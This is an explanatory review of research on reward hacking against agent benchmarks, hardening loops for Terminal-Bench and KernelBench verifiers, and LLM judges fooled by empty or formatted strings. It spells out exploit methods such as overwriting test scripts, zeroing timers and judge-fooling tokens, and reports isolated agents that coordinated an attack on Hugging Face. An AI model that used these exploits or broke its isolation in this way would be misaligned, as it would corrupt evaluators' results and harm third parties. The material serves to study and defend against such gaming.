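Buntz reports that the Berkeley researchers see the exploits they found as a systemic failure of isolation. If so, many of the flaws are ordinary engineering faults with known fixes, such as running the grader on a separate machine and keeping the answers where the agent can't read them. The repair rounds largely support this view, since the benchmarks that stayed secure after one patch had strong isolation, fixed scoring rules and strict handling of the agent's output.

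But isolation has to withstand agents that try to learn about the grader. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to take part mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

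The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, and answers the agents already had would have passed. The investigators' account of the motive is a judgement, because the record was very large and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

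Even perfect isolation would not catch the duplicate payment request. The agent uses the payment app as designed and never touches the verifier, which reads an accurate record and still passes the run. An audit for exploits that raise the score would also miss the duplicate, because a run that includes it gets the same score as the correct run. In the checklist that Wang and colleagues wrote for benchmark designers, the questions on isolation and permissions cover four of the eight classes of flaw. Fixing the other four requires safer input handling, better protected judges, or better scoring rules.

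A broader remedy for unrequested changes is to compare the entire final state with the expected one, as τ-bench does with its database. If the comparison covered every relevant record, it would catch the extra payment request, the extra form field and the music. The designer would have to exempt anything that may legitimately vary and list every acceptable outcome, or the verifier would reject correct runs. The comparison also wouldn't help with the τ²-bench tasks whose correct final state is the starting state.

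Language model judges aren't yet a good substitute. Abrich cites a test of judges on 232 agent runs labelled as having bad side effects. The judge that caught the most identified the problem in only 24.1% of them.

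## Automated attack and repair loops on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench

After the Berkeley team's three rounds of repair, nobody knew whether the patched verifiers still accepted correct work, or whether they would withstand an attacker that had not helped to patch them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June. In their loop, language-model agents repeatedly attack a verifier, patch it and check the patch. A stronger model that took no part in the loop then attacks the patched verifier.

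The attack and repair loop was run on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and on KernelBench. Each KernelBench task is to write a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor (GPU), that computes the same result as a reference program but faster. The verifier compares the two programs' outputs and scores the kernel by its speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's.

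### How many terminal tasks accept an exploit

The loop grew out of *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an audit published in April. The researchers gave three leading models of the time tasks from five terminal benchmarks and instructed them to pass the verifier without doing the work. The models couldn't read the verifier's code. More than 40,000 attempts turned up 395 suspect tasks, and a second round with more attempts per task confirmed 331 of them as exploitable.

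One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the expected command line, and replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the three required lines. A patch that stops one of these tricks leaves the other two. Another task asks the agent to add a line that makes a service wait for its disk. The agent added the line as a comment, which has no effect, but the verifier's text search still found it.

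The publications all report 3,632 successful exploit runs from the audit, but their task counts differ. Zhong and colleagues give 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968 (16%). The October successor to their paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives 409 out of 1,860 (22%). Figures in *Terminal Wrench* show that the total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two of the benchmarks. None of the papers explains why the number of exploitable tasks changed. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the papers variously give 14, 13 or 47 exploitable tasks out of 89.

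A language model classified 75% of 4,848 passing runs as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes. But the exploit class is broad and includes "non-serious" hacks, according to the dataset's documentation, quoted in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026). Terminal-Bench has changed since the audit. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 contains 28 tasks revised after a community review.

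### One round of the loop

Before the loop starts, an agent called the solver attempts the unmodified task honestly. If it fails four times, the researchers drop the task. Each round then has these steps:

1. The attacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. Later attempts can draw on summaries of the failed ones.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and the verifier's code, and edits the verifier or the environment to block the exploit. It can't change the task's instructions. If it thinks the attacker solved the task honestly, it can report that instead.
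3. The solver attempts the task on the patched version. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a log of the failure for another try.

The loop stops and marks the task as robust when all three attacks in a round fail. It also stops after ten rounds of attack, or when the fixer reports an honest solution three times in a row.

KernelBench's verifier read the time from an ordinary Python function. A submission could replace that function with one that always returned zero, which made the speedup infinite. The fixer can patch this by moving the timing into a process that the submission can't alter.

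Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as attacker and fixer, and gave it two advantages. The attacker could read the verifier's code for the first eight rounds, whereas an agent under evaluation normally sees only the task. Fixers working on different tasks also shared a pool of general defences. All KernelBench tasks use the same timing code, so without the pool a hundred fixers would each need to work out the same repair. When new defences reach the pool, a task's next round is used to import them instead of to run an attack, but this never happens two rounds in a row.

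### KernelBench: zero successes and an unfinished search

The loop ran for about a day on KernelBench's 100 easiest tasks. Because these tasks share one verifier, the researchers tested the outcome on a single task, square matrix multiplication. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the verifier 133 times with descriptions of 15 published exploits ("hinted") and 49 times without them ("unhinted"), and it couldn't see the verifier's code in either case. An attack counted as successful if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12x.

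| Version of the verifier | Hinted attacks that succeed | Unhinted attacks that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iterations 8, 11 and 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The rise at iteration 5 is related to a repair made after the run. To save time, the KernelBench run had checked patches only against the reference solution, which never uses the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code. The fixer blocked that function, although the task's instructions show solutions that use it, and the loop did not detect the mistake. The final verifier therefore rejected every honest attempt. One extra call to the fixer after the run relaxed two of the strictest defences, and the researchers applied the same change to earlier versions to get the figures above.

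Before that change, the iteration 5 verifier let through only 5% of hinted attacks and no unhinted ones, but it also passed no honest work. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the rise. The over-strict checks were probably blocking most attacks at that stage, so relaxing them let the exploits back in, while by iteration 8 other defences were in place. Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked each version, but the success rate of its unhinted attacks didn't jump; it stayed at 2% at iteration 5, then fell to zero.

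The fixer found the problem on its own once, at iteration 11, when it tried a made-up solution on its imported defences and the solution failed. It then narrowed the check that had rejected it. After that, Gemini's honest attempts passed 94% of the time, but Opus's passed only 22%. Two rounds later, further imports from the pool had overwritten the correction.

By the rule of three, zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the verifier, so no attacker adapted to a patched verifier. They argue that this makes no difference for attackers who can't see the verifier and get no feedback, but a model in training does get feedback.

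The attacker inside the loop, which could read the verifier's code, was still finding new exploits after 14 iterations. One exploit slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up the submission. It searched memory for the reference program and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run, producing a reported speedup of 93,862x. This exploit doesn't strictly require access to the verifier's code, but it appeared in none of 49 blind attempts on the same task.

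### Terminal-Bench: smaller gains and more rejected work

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a language model as solver, the loop cut the success rate of attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%. The success rate with published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. People devised those exploits, which tamper with the programs that the verifier relies on. The most effective one leaves a background process running that waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it with a script that awards a pass. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterwards. After hardening, at least one of the eight published exploits still worked on about 92% of the tasks.

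Honest attempts passed 65% of the time after hardening, down from 76%. In one task, the agent has to debug a logistic regression. Exploits had faked the signal that the calculation had finished, so the fixer added tests that compare the calculation's intermediate results with a reference. These tests also reject an honest solution that adds a standard correction term.

Some patches also made tasks easier to exploit. When the in-loop attacker couldn't read the verifier's code, the published exploits succeeded slightly more often against the hardened tasks than against the originals (56% versus 52%). The gap widened after a model removed honest solutions from the count (51% versus 43%). Zhong and colleagues suggest that this attacker never tried this type of exploit, so the fixers left it open and added new shell commands that it could hijack.

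### What a separate sandbox contributes

Zeng and colleagues first move the grader to a separate container. They run the reference solution in a disposable container and use the files it changes to draw up a list of outputs. After each run, only the listed files go to a fresh container that holds the grader. The list is broad at first, usually covering the whole working directory, and the fixer can shorten it later.

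Their loop uses GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench, and the attacker inside it can always read the verifier's code. The stronger models that then attack the result are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three attempts per task under each condition. The 102 tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the original success rates aren't typical of the benchmark. These are Opus 5's results:

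| Attempt by Opus 5 | Original | Sandbox only | 15 iterations, no sandbox | Sandbox and 15 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind attack | 69.9% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 12.1% |
| Blind attack with published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 82.0% | 5.2% |
| Verifier-aware attack | 99.3% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The published exploits are the same eight as in the June paper, and all of them need the agent and the verifier to share an environment. The sandbox stopped most of them immediately, while 15 iterations without it stopped few. This supports the Berkeley researchers' emphasis on isolation for that class of exploit. But the sandbox alone did almost nothing against an attacker who reads the verifier's code, and Sol's verifier-aware success rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. Neither the sandbox nor the iterations work well alone against such an attacker.

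The sandbox still receives files from the agent, and those files can contain attacks. In a task to fix the astronomy library Astropy, the first sandbox copied the agent's entire working directory, including tests that the agent had replaced. The fixer limited the copying to one file and added its own tests. The attacker's file disabled the comparison function those tests used. The fixer wrote a separate one, and the next attack overwrote it. Later attacks supplied ready-made answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the test run early. After the final repair, three verifier-aware attacks by Opus 5 all failed.

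### The curve flattens

Zeng and colleagues froze the Terminal-Bench verifiers at several checkpoints and had Opus 5 attack each version. Each gain below is the drop in Opus 5's success since the previous checkpoint, divided by the number of iterations between the two checkpoints.

| Iteration | Verifier-aware success per attempt | Gain per iteration (points) | Blind success per attempt | Gain per iteration (points) |
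|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sandbox only) | 96.1% | – | 30.1% | – |
| 2 | 76.8% | 9.7 | 18.3% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 72.9% | 1.3 | 13.1% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 67.0% | 1.2 | 12.7% | 0.1 |
| 15 | 63.1% | 0.8 | 12.1% | 0.1 |

In the first two iterations, the loop stopped more than half of the blind attacks it would ever stop, and it made hardly any further progress on them after the fifth. The success rate of verifier-aware attacks kept falling, but slowly, dropping by about an eighth between iterations 5 and 15. Under the k/t law for software reliability, three times as much testing would cut the failure rate by two thirds. However, iterations aren't hours of testing, and an attacker who can read the code needs only one remaining hole.

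The end of the curve is also imprecise. Each checkpoint rests on about 306 attempts, so the last drop, 3.9 points, is only about one standard error. The loop also stops early on tasks it declares robust, so later iterations worked on fewer tasks, which may explain part of the slowdown. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether another 15 iterations would bring verifier-aware success to 55% or leave it near 63%. Testing this would be affordable, since the whole run cost roughly $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

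Alternating between attack and repair worked better than collecting attacks first and patching once. A single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks left the success rate of verifier-aware attacks at 83.3% with validation and 72.5% without it. But the single repair cost about a sixth as much, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of iterating.

KernelBench shows a much wider gap between blind and verifier-aware attacks. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to harden 53 tasks, after moving the timing out of the submission's reach. The results afterwards were:

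| Attacker | Blind success per attempt | Verifier-aware success per attempt | Tasks with at least one verifier-aware success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 62.9% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 81.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 44.0% | 75.5% |

The June paper measured its 0% only against blind attackers. These results don't contradict that figure, but they show that a blind test is weak evidence about an attacker who knows the code. The loop accounts for little of the low rates in the blind column, because the sandbox and the protected timer had already reduced those rates to between 0% and 3.1%.

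### Honest solutions lost to patches

A fixer can always lower attack success by making the verifier reject more submissions, so in the October loop a patch has to pass three checks before it takes effect. First, a model reviews it for changes to what counts as completing the task. Every stored honest solution must still pass. Then a new solver, with no access to the reference solution or the verifier's code, has to complete the task.

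Without these checks, the loop produced a stricter verifier. Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks on Terminal-Bench ended up succeeding 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% in the full loop, but its honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time, compared with 91.2%. Anyone who looked only at attack success would have preferred the worse verifier. Most of the drop in honest success came early, and the rate was already down to 74.8% after two iterations.

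Stored solutions can't represent every honest approach. For a task that asks for a command-line image classifier, one patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new solver's program because it depended on a helper file that the patched output list left out. The fixer restored the file to the list and kept its defence. Even with all three checks, hardening reduced Gemini's honest success from 92.5% to 84.5% on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, and Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks still succeeded 74.2% of the time.

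### Who decides that an attack succeeded

In the October study, an attack counted only if it earned the required reward and GPT-5.6 Sol judged it an exploit, so Sol judged its own attacks as well as those of the other models. The June study's main figures counted every attack that passed the verifier, but a judge later classed 10% of the passing attacks on Terminal-Bench as honest solutions. With those removed, the unhinted result was a fall of 18.8 points instead of 22.5.

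Such judgements are harder to make without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score runs for suspicious behaviour, with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of exploits when it could read the attacker's reasoning and 44% when it saw only actions and their results. Hiding explicit mentions of hacking reduced detection most for exploits that resemble honest work, such as a trivially simple method that happens to pass. If these exploits are also the most likely to survive hardening, the October success rates after hardening may be too low.

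### The attacker's repertoire and budget

Both papers acknowledge that the loop fixes only the exploits its attacker finds. With a blind attacker and no shared pool, the June loop classified the KernelBench verifier as robust after two iterations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints had fallen from 76% to 20%, but Opus 4.7's was still 61%, the same as on the original verifier. The loop's attacker was also a Gemini model, so it may have found mainly the exploits that other Gemini models would try.

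Zhong and colleagues use the same kind of overlap to defend the loop. They argue that if the in-loop attacker and the agent under evaluation come from the same generation and learned from similar data, the attacker is unlikely to miss what the agent would find. That may hold for a developer who hardens a training environment with a copy of the model in training, but Opus 4.7's results suggest it's a poor assumption for a public benchmark that models from several companies will attempt.

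More iterations don't make up for missing information. When the October loop's attacker had as many chances as in the full loop but couldn't read the verifier's code, blind success by Opus 5 was 26.8% after two iterations and 25.8% after fifteen.

Even an attacker that reads the code can give up too soon. One KernelBench task asks for a faster way to average the numbers in a large array. The first exploits tampered with or copied the saved reference results. After repairs, the attacker returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs. The fixer made the verifier check the timed results too, so the attacker computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time. The fixer then supplied new input for every timed run. Three more attacks failed, and the loop marked the task as robust. The verifier timed only the GPU, so Opus 5 later beat it by doing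 the calculation on the CPU and giving the GPU only trivial work.

### Properties the verifier cannot observe

That last exploit worked because the verifier measured the wrong processor, which a designer could fix by changing the measurement. The verifier for a Terminal-Bench task about secure file deletion is harder to repair. The task requires the agent to use the program shred, which overwrites a file several times so that nobody can recover it from the disk. The verifier runs inside a container with no access to the underlying file system, so it can check that the file is gone but not whether the agent shredded it or only deleted it.

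The verifier observes the same thing whether a run shreds the file or only deletes it, so it has to give both runs the same verdict. But the intended standard accepts the first run and rejects the second, so the verifier will be wrong about one of them whatever code the fixer writes. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a task needs a different evaluation infrastructure, one in which the two runs leave different evidence.

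Some tasks need less drastic changes. In one, the agent must find suspicious web requests by capturing network traffic, but the verifier checks only the addresses in the agent's report. An agent passed by reading the addresses in the application's source code instead. Both methods produce the same report, but a verifier that also received a trustworthy record of the agent's commands could distinguish them.

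## Language models as judges: attack, retraining and fresh attack

Developers often use language models as judges for essays, which no test suite can grade, and for mathematical answers whose notation a rule-based checker might not handle. But a judge grades text that the submitter chose, and it passes some short texts that have no content.

### What a judge reads

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) uses a typical prompt for judging with a reference answer. The prompt instructs the judge to compare the final answer in a solution with the reference, ignore differences in form, and output only YES or NO, with NO for an unclear or incomplete solution. The question, the submitted solution and the reference answer follow. The model then assigns a score to every word it could write next. The submission passes if the score for YES (z_Yes) is higher than the score for NO (z_No), which means F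 = z_No − z_Yes is below zero.

A judge without a reference answer relies on the model's own knowledge. In the common pairwise form, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge briefly explains which is better, then picks A or B. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shuffled the order of the answers and used a prompt that warned against favouring a position, but all nine judges still leaned towards A.

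AlpacaEval 2.0 is a pairwise benchmark, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, could achieve a high win rate. The text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt and didn't answer the question. A reference answer ought to prevent this, since the judge then only has to compare two answers, and a null model gives none.

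### Passing with a colon

In practice, a reference answer gives much less protection than that. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed the problem when a model in training began to write only phrases like "Thought process:" and its judge kept rewarding them. They then tried ten responses that contained no answer on ten existing judges, using problems from five datasets. The responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

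The table shows the false-positive rates for seven of the judges and how well each agreed with people on 500 real solutions. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Average false-positive rate | Worst rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
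| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

OpenAI's o1 averaged 6.0% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, with worst cases of 37.3% and 57.7%.

A judge's agreement with people hardly predicts these rates. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, but passed empty responses five times as often. The 500 solutions were a model's real attempts at the problems, so most of the wrong ones contained an answer that could be compared with the reference. These solutions therefore provide no evidence about how judges grade responses that contain no answer.

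Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help either. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, doing both raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the fault by retraining. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For a sample of 20,000, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO. A typical one contains the phrase "we need to find the mode, median, and average" but no answer. None of the added sentences matched the ten test responses.

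The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on all 180,000 examples, called Master-RM, passed the test responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. Its accuracy on a public test of judges was 94.5%, against 89.1% for the model it started from, so it hadn't become too strict. Much of the reduction in the pass rate came from the 160,000 ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge trained from the same model on those examples alone, averaged 1.1%, although its worst rate was 11.5%.

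### Searching the text a model would write anyway

Zhao and colleagues had collected their ten responses by hand. Li and colleagues automated the search, using the judge model's own predictions about what a solution would say:

1. Give the model a question and the heading under which a solution would appear, with no instruction to grade anything.
2. List the 300 likeliest first tokens (words or pieces of words). Extend them by one token and keep the 200 likeliest strings, then continue with ever fewer strings, down to five of length seven.
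3. Put each of the 690 strings into the full judging prompt as the entire solution, and keep those that push F below zero.
4. Repeat this for 50 questions.

This takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU for each judge and dataset. A language model might plausibly write these strings, so a model in training could come across them by itself.

Li and colleagues attacked six general-purpose judges on four datasets. The false-positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs. The ten responses from the earlier paper, scored in the same way, averaged 54% to 72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on GSM8K.

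These rates count an attack on a problem as successful if any string in the collection gets a pass, so they depend heavily on how many strings the attacker can try. For Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, the top-ranked string alone succeeded on 32.7% of problems, the top 70 on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%.

A more realistic test added one string to the end of a wrong answer, such as "Final answer: 12". Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% of these answers, Llama-3.2-3B accepted 27.5%, and the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges accepted between 3.5% and 23%. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM accepted none.

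Master-RM did less well when the strings replaced the whole solution. In this study, it passed the ten original responses at most 0.02% of the time, but it passed the new strings between 2.3% and 9.6% of the time, depending on the dataset. The new strings all came from searches on other models, not on Master-RM itself.

The two papers report very different results for some judges. Omni-Judge passed one of the ten responses on up to 54.1% of problems in the first paper, but all ten together earned passes on at most 0.34% in the second. The most likely reason is that the teams prompted the judge or read its verdict differently. If so, a false-positive rate depends on the judge's prompt and settings as well as the judge itself, and may not apply to another team's set-up.

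### Retrained judges against new strings

Li and colleagues then used their strings to retrain three judges on 10,000 examples each. Half were correct answers in casual wording. The rest were bare strings, ordinary wrong answers, and strings embedded in plausible solutions. They trained each judge on strings from its own model family and tested it on strings from other families.

Later they repeated the search on two of the general-purpose models with a different random selection of questions, and kept the 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. The table gives false-positive rates for strings that replace the whole solution:

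| Judge and choice of training strings | Other families' strings, before retraining | Other families' strings, after retraining | New strings, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, chosen at random | 30.4% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, nine kinds in equal shares | 30.4% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, chosen at random | 1.5% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, chosen at random | 98.3% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

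Qwen3-30B looked almost completely repaired on the first test, but the new strings succeeded against it on about a tenth of problems. Part of the rise may come only from testing more strings. The first test used a few hundred and the second almost 4,000, and a problem counts as beaten if any one string succeeds.

Retraining still made a large difference when the judge was used in training. With Qwen3-30B as the source of reward, the average number of false positives per run of 8,000 answers fell from 655 to 42, as mentioned earlier. A few runs with unusually many false positives inflated the first average, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40.

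Li and colleagues also searched the retrained judges directly for attack strings. The search succeeded in none of 50 attempts on Omni-Judge, none of 807 on Qwen3-30B and 18 of 685 on Multi-sub RM. These low rates overstate how well the retraining worked, because the search tries only strings to which the searched model itself assigns high probability, and it missed many working strings that other models produced. An evaluator who attacks a judge only with that judge's own predictions will probably overrate it.

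### Removing examples and removing causes

Retraining gives a judge examples of strings labelled as wrong, and which other strings it learns to reject depends on those examples. With randomly chosen strings, retraining cut Omni-Judge's false positive rate from 99.1% to zero on strings from its own family but left it unchanged on strings from other families. On the dataset where it did worst, 99% of the remaining false positives came from strings that imitate the prompt's "Reference Answer" heading. Only two of the 265 available training strings were of that kind.

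Adding more examples can make the repair worse. Ten strings spread across the nine kinds lowered Omni-Judge's rate on other families' strings to 4.0%. With fifty strings, most of the additions came from two kinds, and the rate rose to 99.9%, far above the unrepaired judge's rate. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the effect didn't appear in Multi-sub RM.

A patch can remove the cause of a whole kind of attack. Many of the strings that fool Omni-Judge contain chat markers that separate speakers, or headings like those in the prompt. They probably work because the judge receives its instructions and the submission as one continuous text. When Li and colleagues dropped all these strings from the test, the rate at which Omni-Judge was fooled fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Stripping the markers from submissions before grading might stop most of these attacks, although the team didn't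 try it on this judge.

The same approach fails on Qwen3-30B. Its rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, and when the team did strip markers from the strings, the rate didn't fall at all. Ordinary words are enough to fool this judge. The word "Okay," alone earned a pass on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the dataset. No filter can ban ordinary words without damaging honest solutions.

Another cause may be that a judge that can see the question supplies the missing answer itself. In one run that Li and colleagues recorded, the submission was a programming term repeated over thirty times. The judge wrote that the number was 120, the reference answer, and passed the submission. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics. On general reasoning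 questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. This is a promising repair for mathematics, but they tested it only on the same ten responses. A fresh search for responses that fool the judge under the shorter prompt would be a much better test.

The type of model may also affect how easily a judge is fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, whereas verifiers trained to classify answers directly remained robust.

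Retraining a judge on examples of its failures can partly correct their underlying cause. After retraining on adversarial strings, Qwen3-30B also nearly stopped passing completely empty answers, an exploit that models had discovered on their own during training runs. The retrained judge had therefore learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings, but not the whole intended standard.

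### Safety judges compared with people

Researchers who attack the safety training of language models also rely on judges. They try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and a judge grades the attempt by classifying the reply as harmful or harmless. A false positive here is a harmless reply that the judge marks as a successful attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, compared four widely used safety judges with human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four models, directly and with four methods of attack. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid others to label the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

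They then selected 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack. On replies to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model.

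A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. For Llama-3.1-8B and one judge, the chance that a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

The claim that these judges are little better than a coin flip applies only to replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People labelled only those replies to save labour. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so accuracy on all replies would be considerably higher. The human raters also counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a stricter definition of harm would disagree with them even when it had read the reply correctly.

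An attack's reported success depends on which replies the judge flags, so false positives inflate it, especially for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, it would flag about ten out of 10,000 on average, and almost certainly at least one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

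Combining the four judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three all got wrong. It would have stayed near 54% if the judges' errors had been independent.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. The majority label counted as correct. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

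n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. Kohli measured a correlation of φ = 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. As the number of judges grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as only about 2.6 votes.

A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

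Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to the correlation between them, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before voting raised the correlation. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.

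Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. On a test of which of two answers is better, it was worth 2.0, and the best single judge scored 95.5% against the panel's 92.7%. A panel can still protect against picking a bad judge, since nobody knows in advance which one will be best.

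None of these items was an attack. An attacker has to find a string that fools most of the panel, which is harder than fooling one judge if the judges' weaknesses differ. Gupta and Joshi mention a way of combining votes that models the shared causes of judges' errors, and it neutralised two of the trigger phrases. However, different judges do share some weaknesses, because strings that Li and colleagues found on general-purpose models fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of problems in three datasets. Master-RM rejected most of the same strings, so it would have stopped most of the attacks on its own as well as on a panel that gave it a veto.

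## Reward models and verifiers under training pressure

A developer who samples many solutions from a model and keeps those that pass a grader also keeps the wrong solutions that the grader passes by mistake. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are right, and the grader passes every right one and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 100 right solutions and 99 wrong ones pass, so about half of the accepted solutions are wrong, even though the grader judged 99% of the candidates correctly.

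On harder tasks, a larger share of the accepted solutions is wrong. If only one candidate in a thousand is right, 10 right solutions and about 100 wrong ones pass, so about 91% of the accepted solutions are wrong. Sampling until a solution passes doesn't fix this. In the first example, it still produces a wrong solution about half the time, however many attempts are allowed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Stroebl and colleagues that false positives in unit tests limit repeated sampling in this way.

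Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the model and therefore what it writes next. In a common method called GRPO, the model in training (the policy) writes a group of responses to each question, and the grader gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely.

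If all eight responses in a group are wrong but the grader passes one, the average reward is 0.125, so the passing response has an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The update makes the false positive more likely, as it would a correct answer. If all eight responses pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random errors and the index J

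Write r* for the correct verdict on a response, 1 or 0. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right responses that it rejects. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the response is right, then

expected verdict = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·r*

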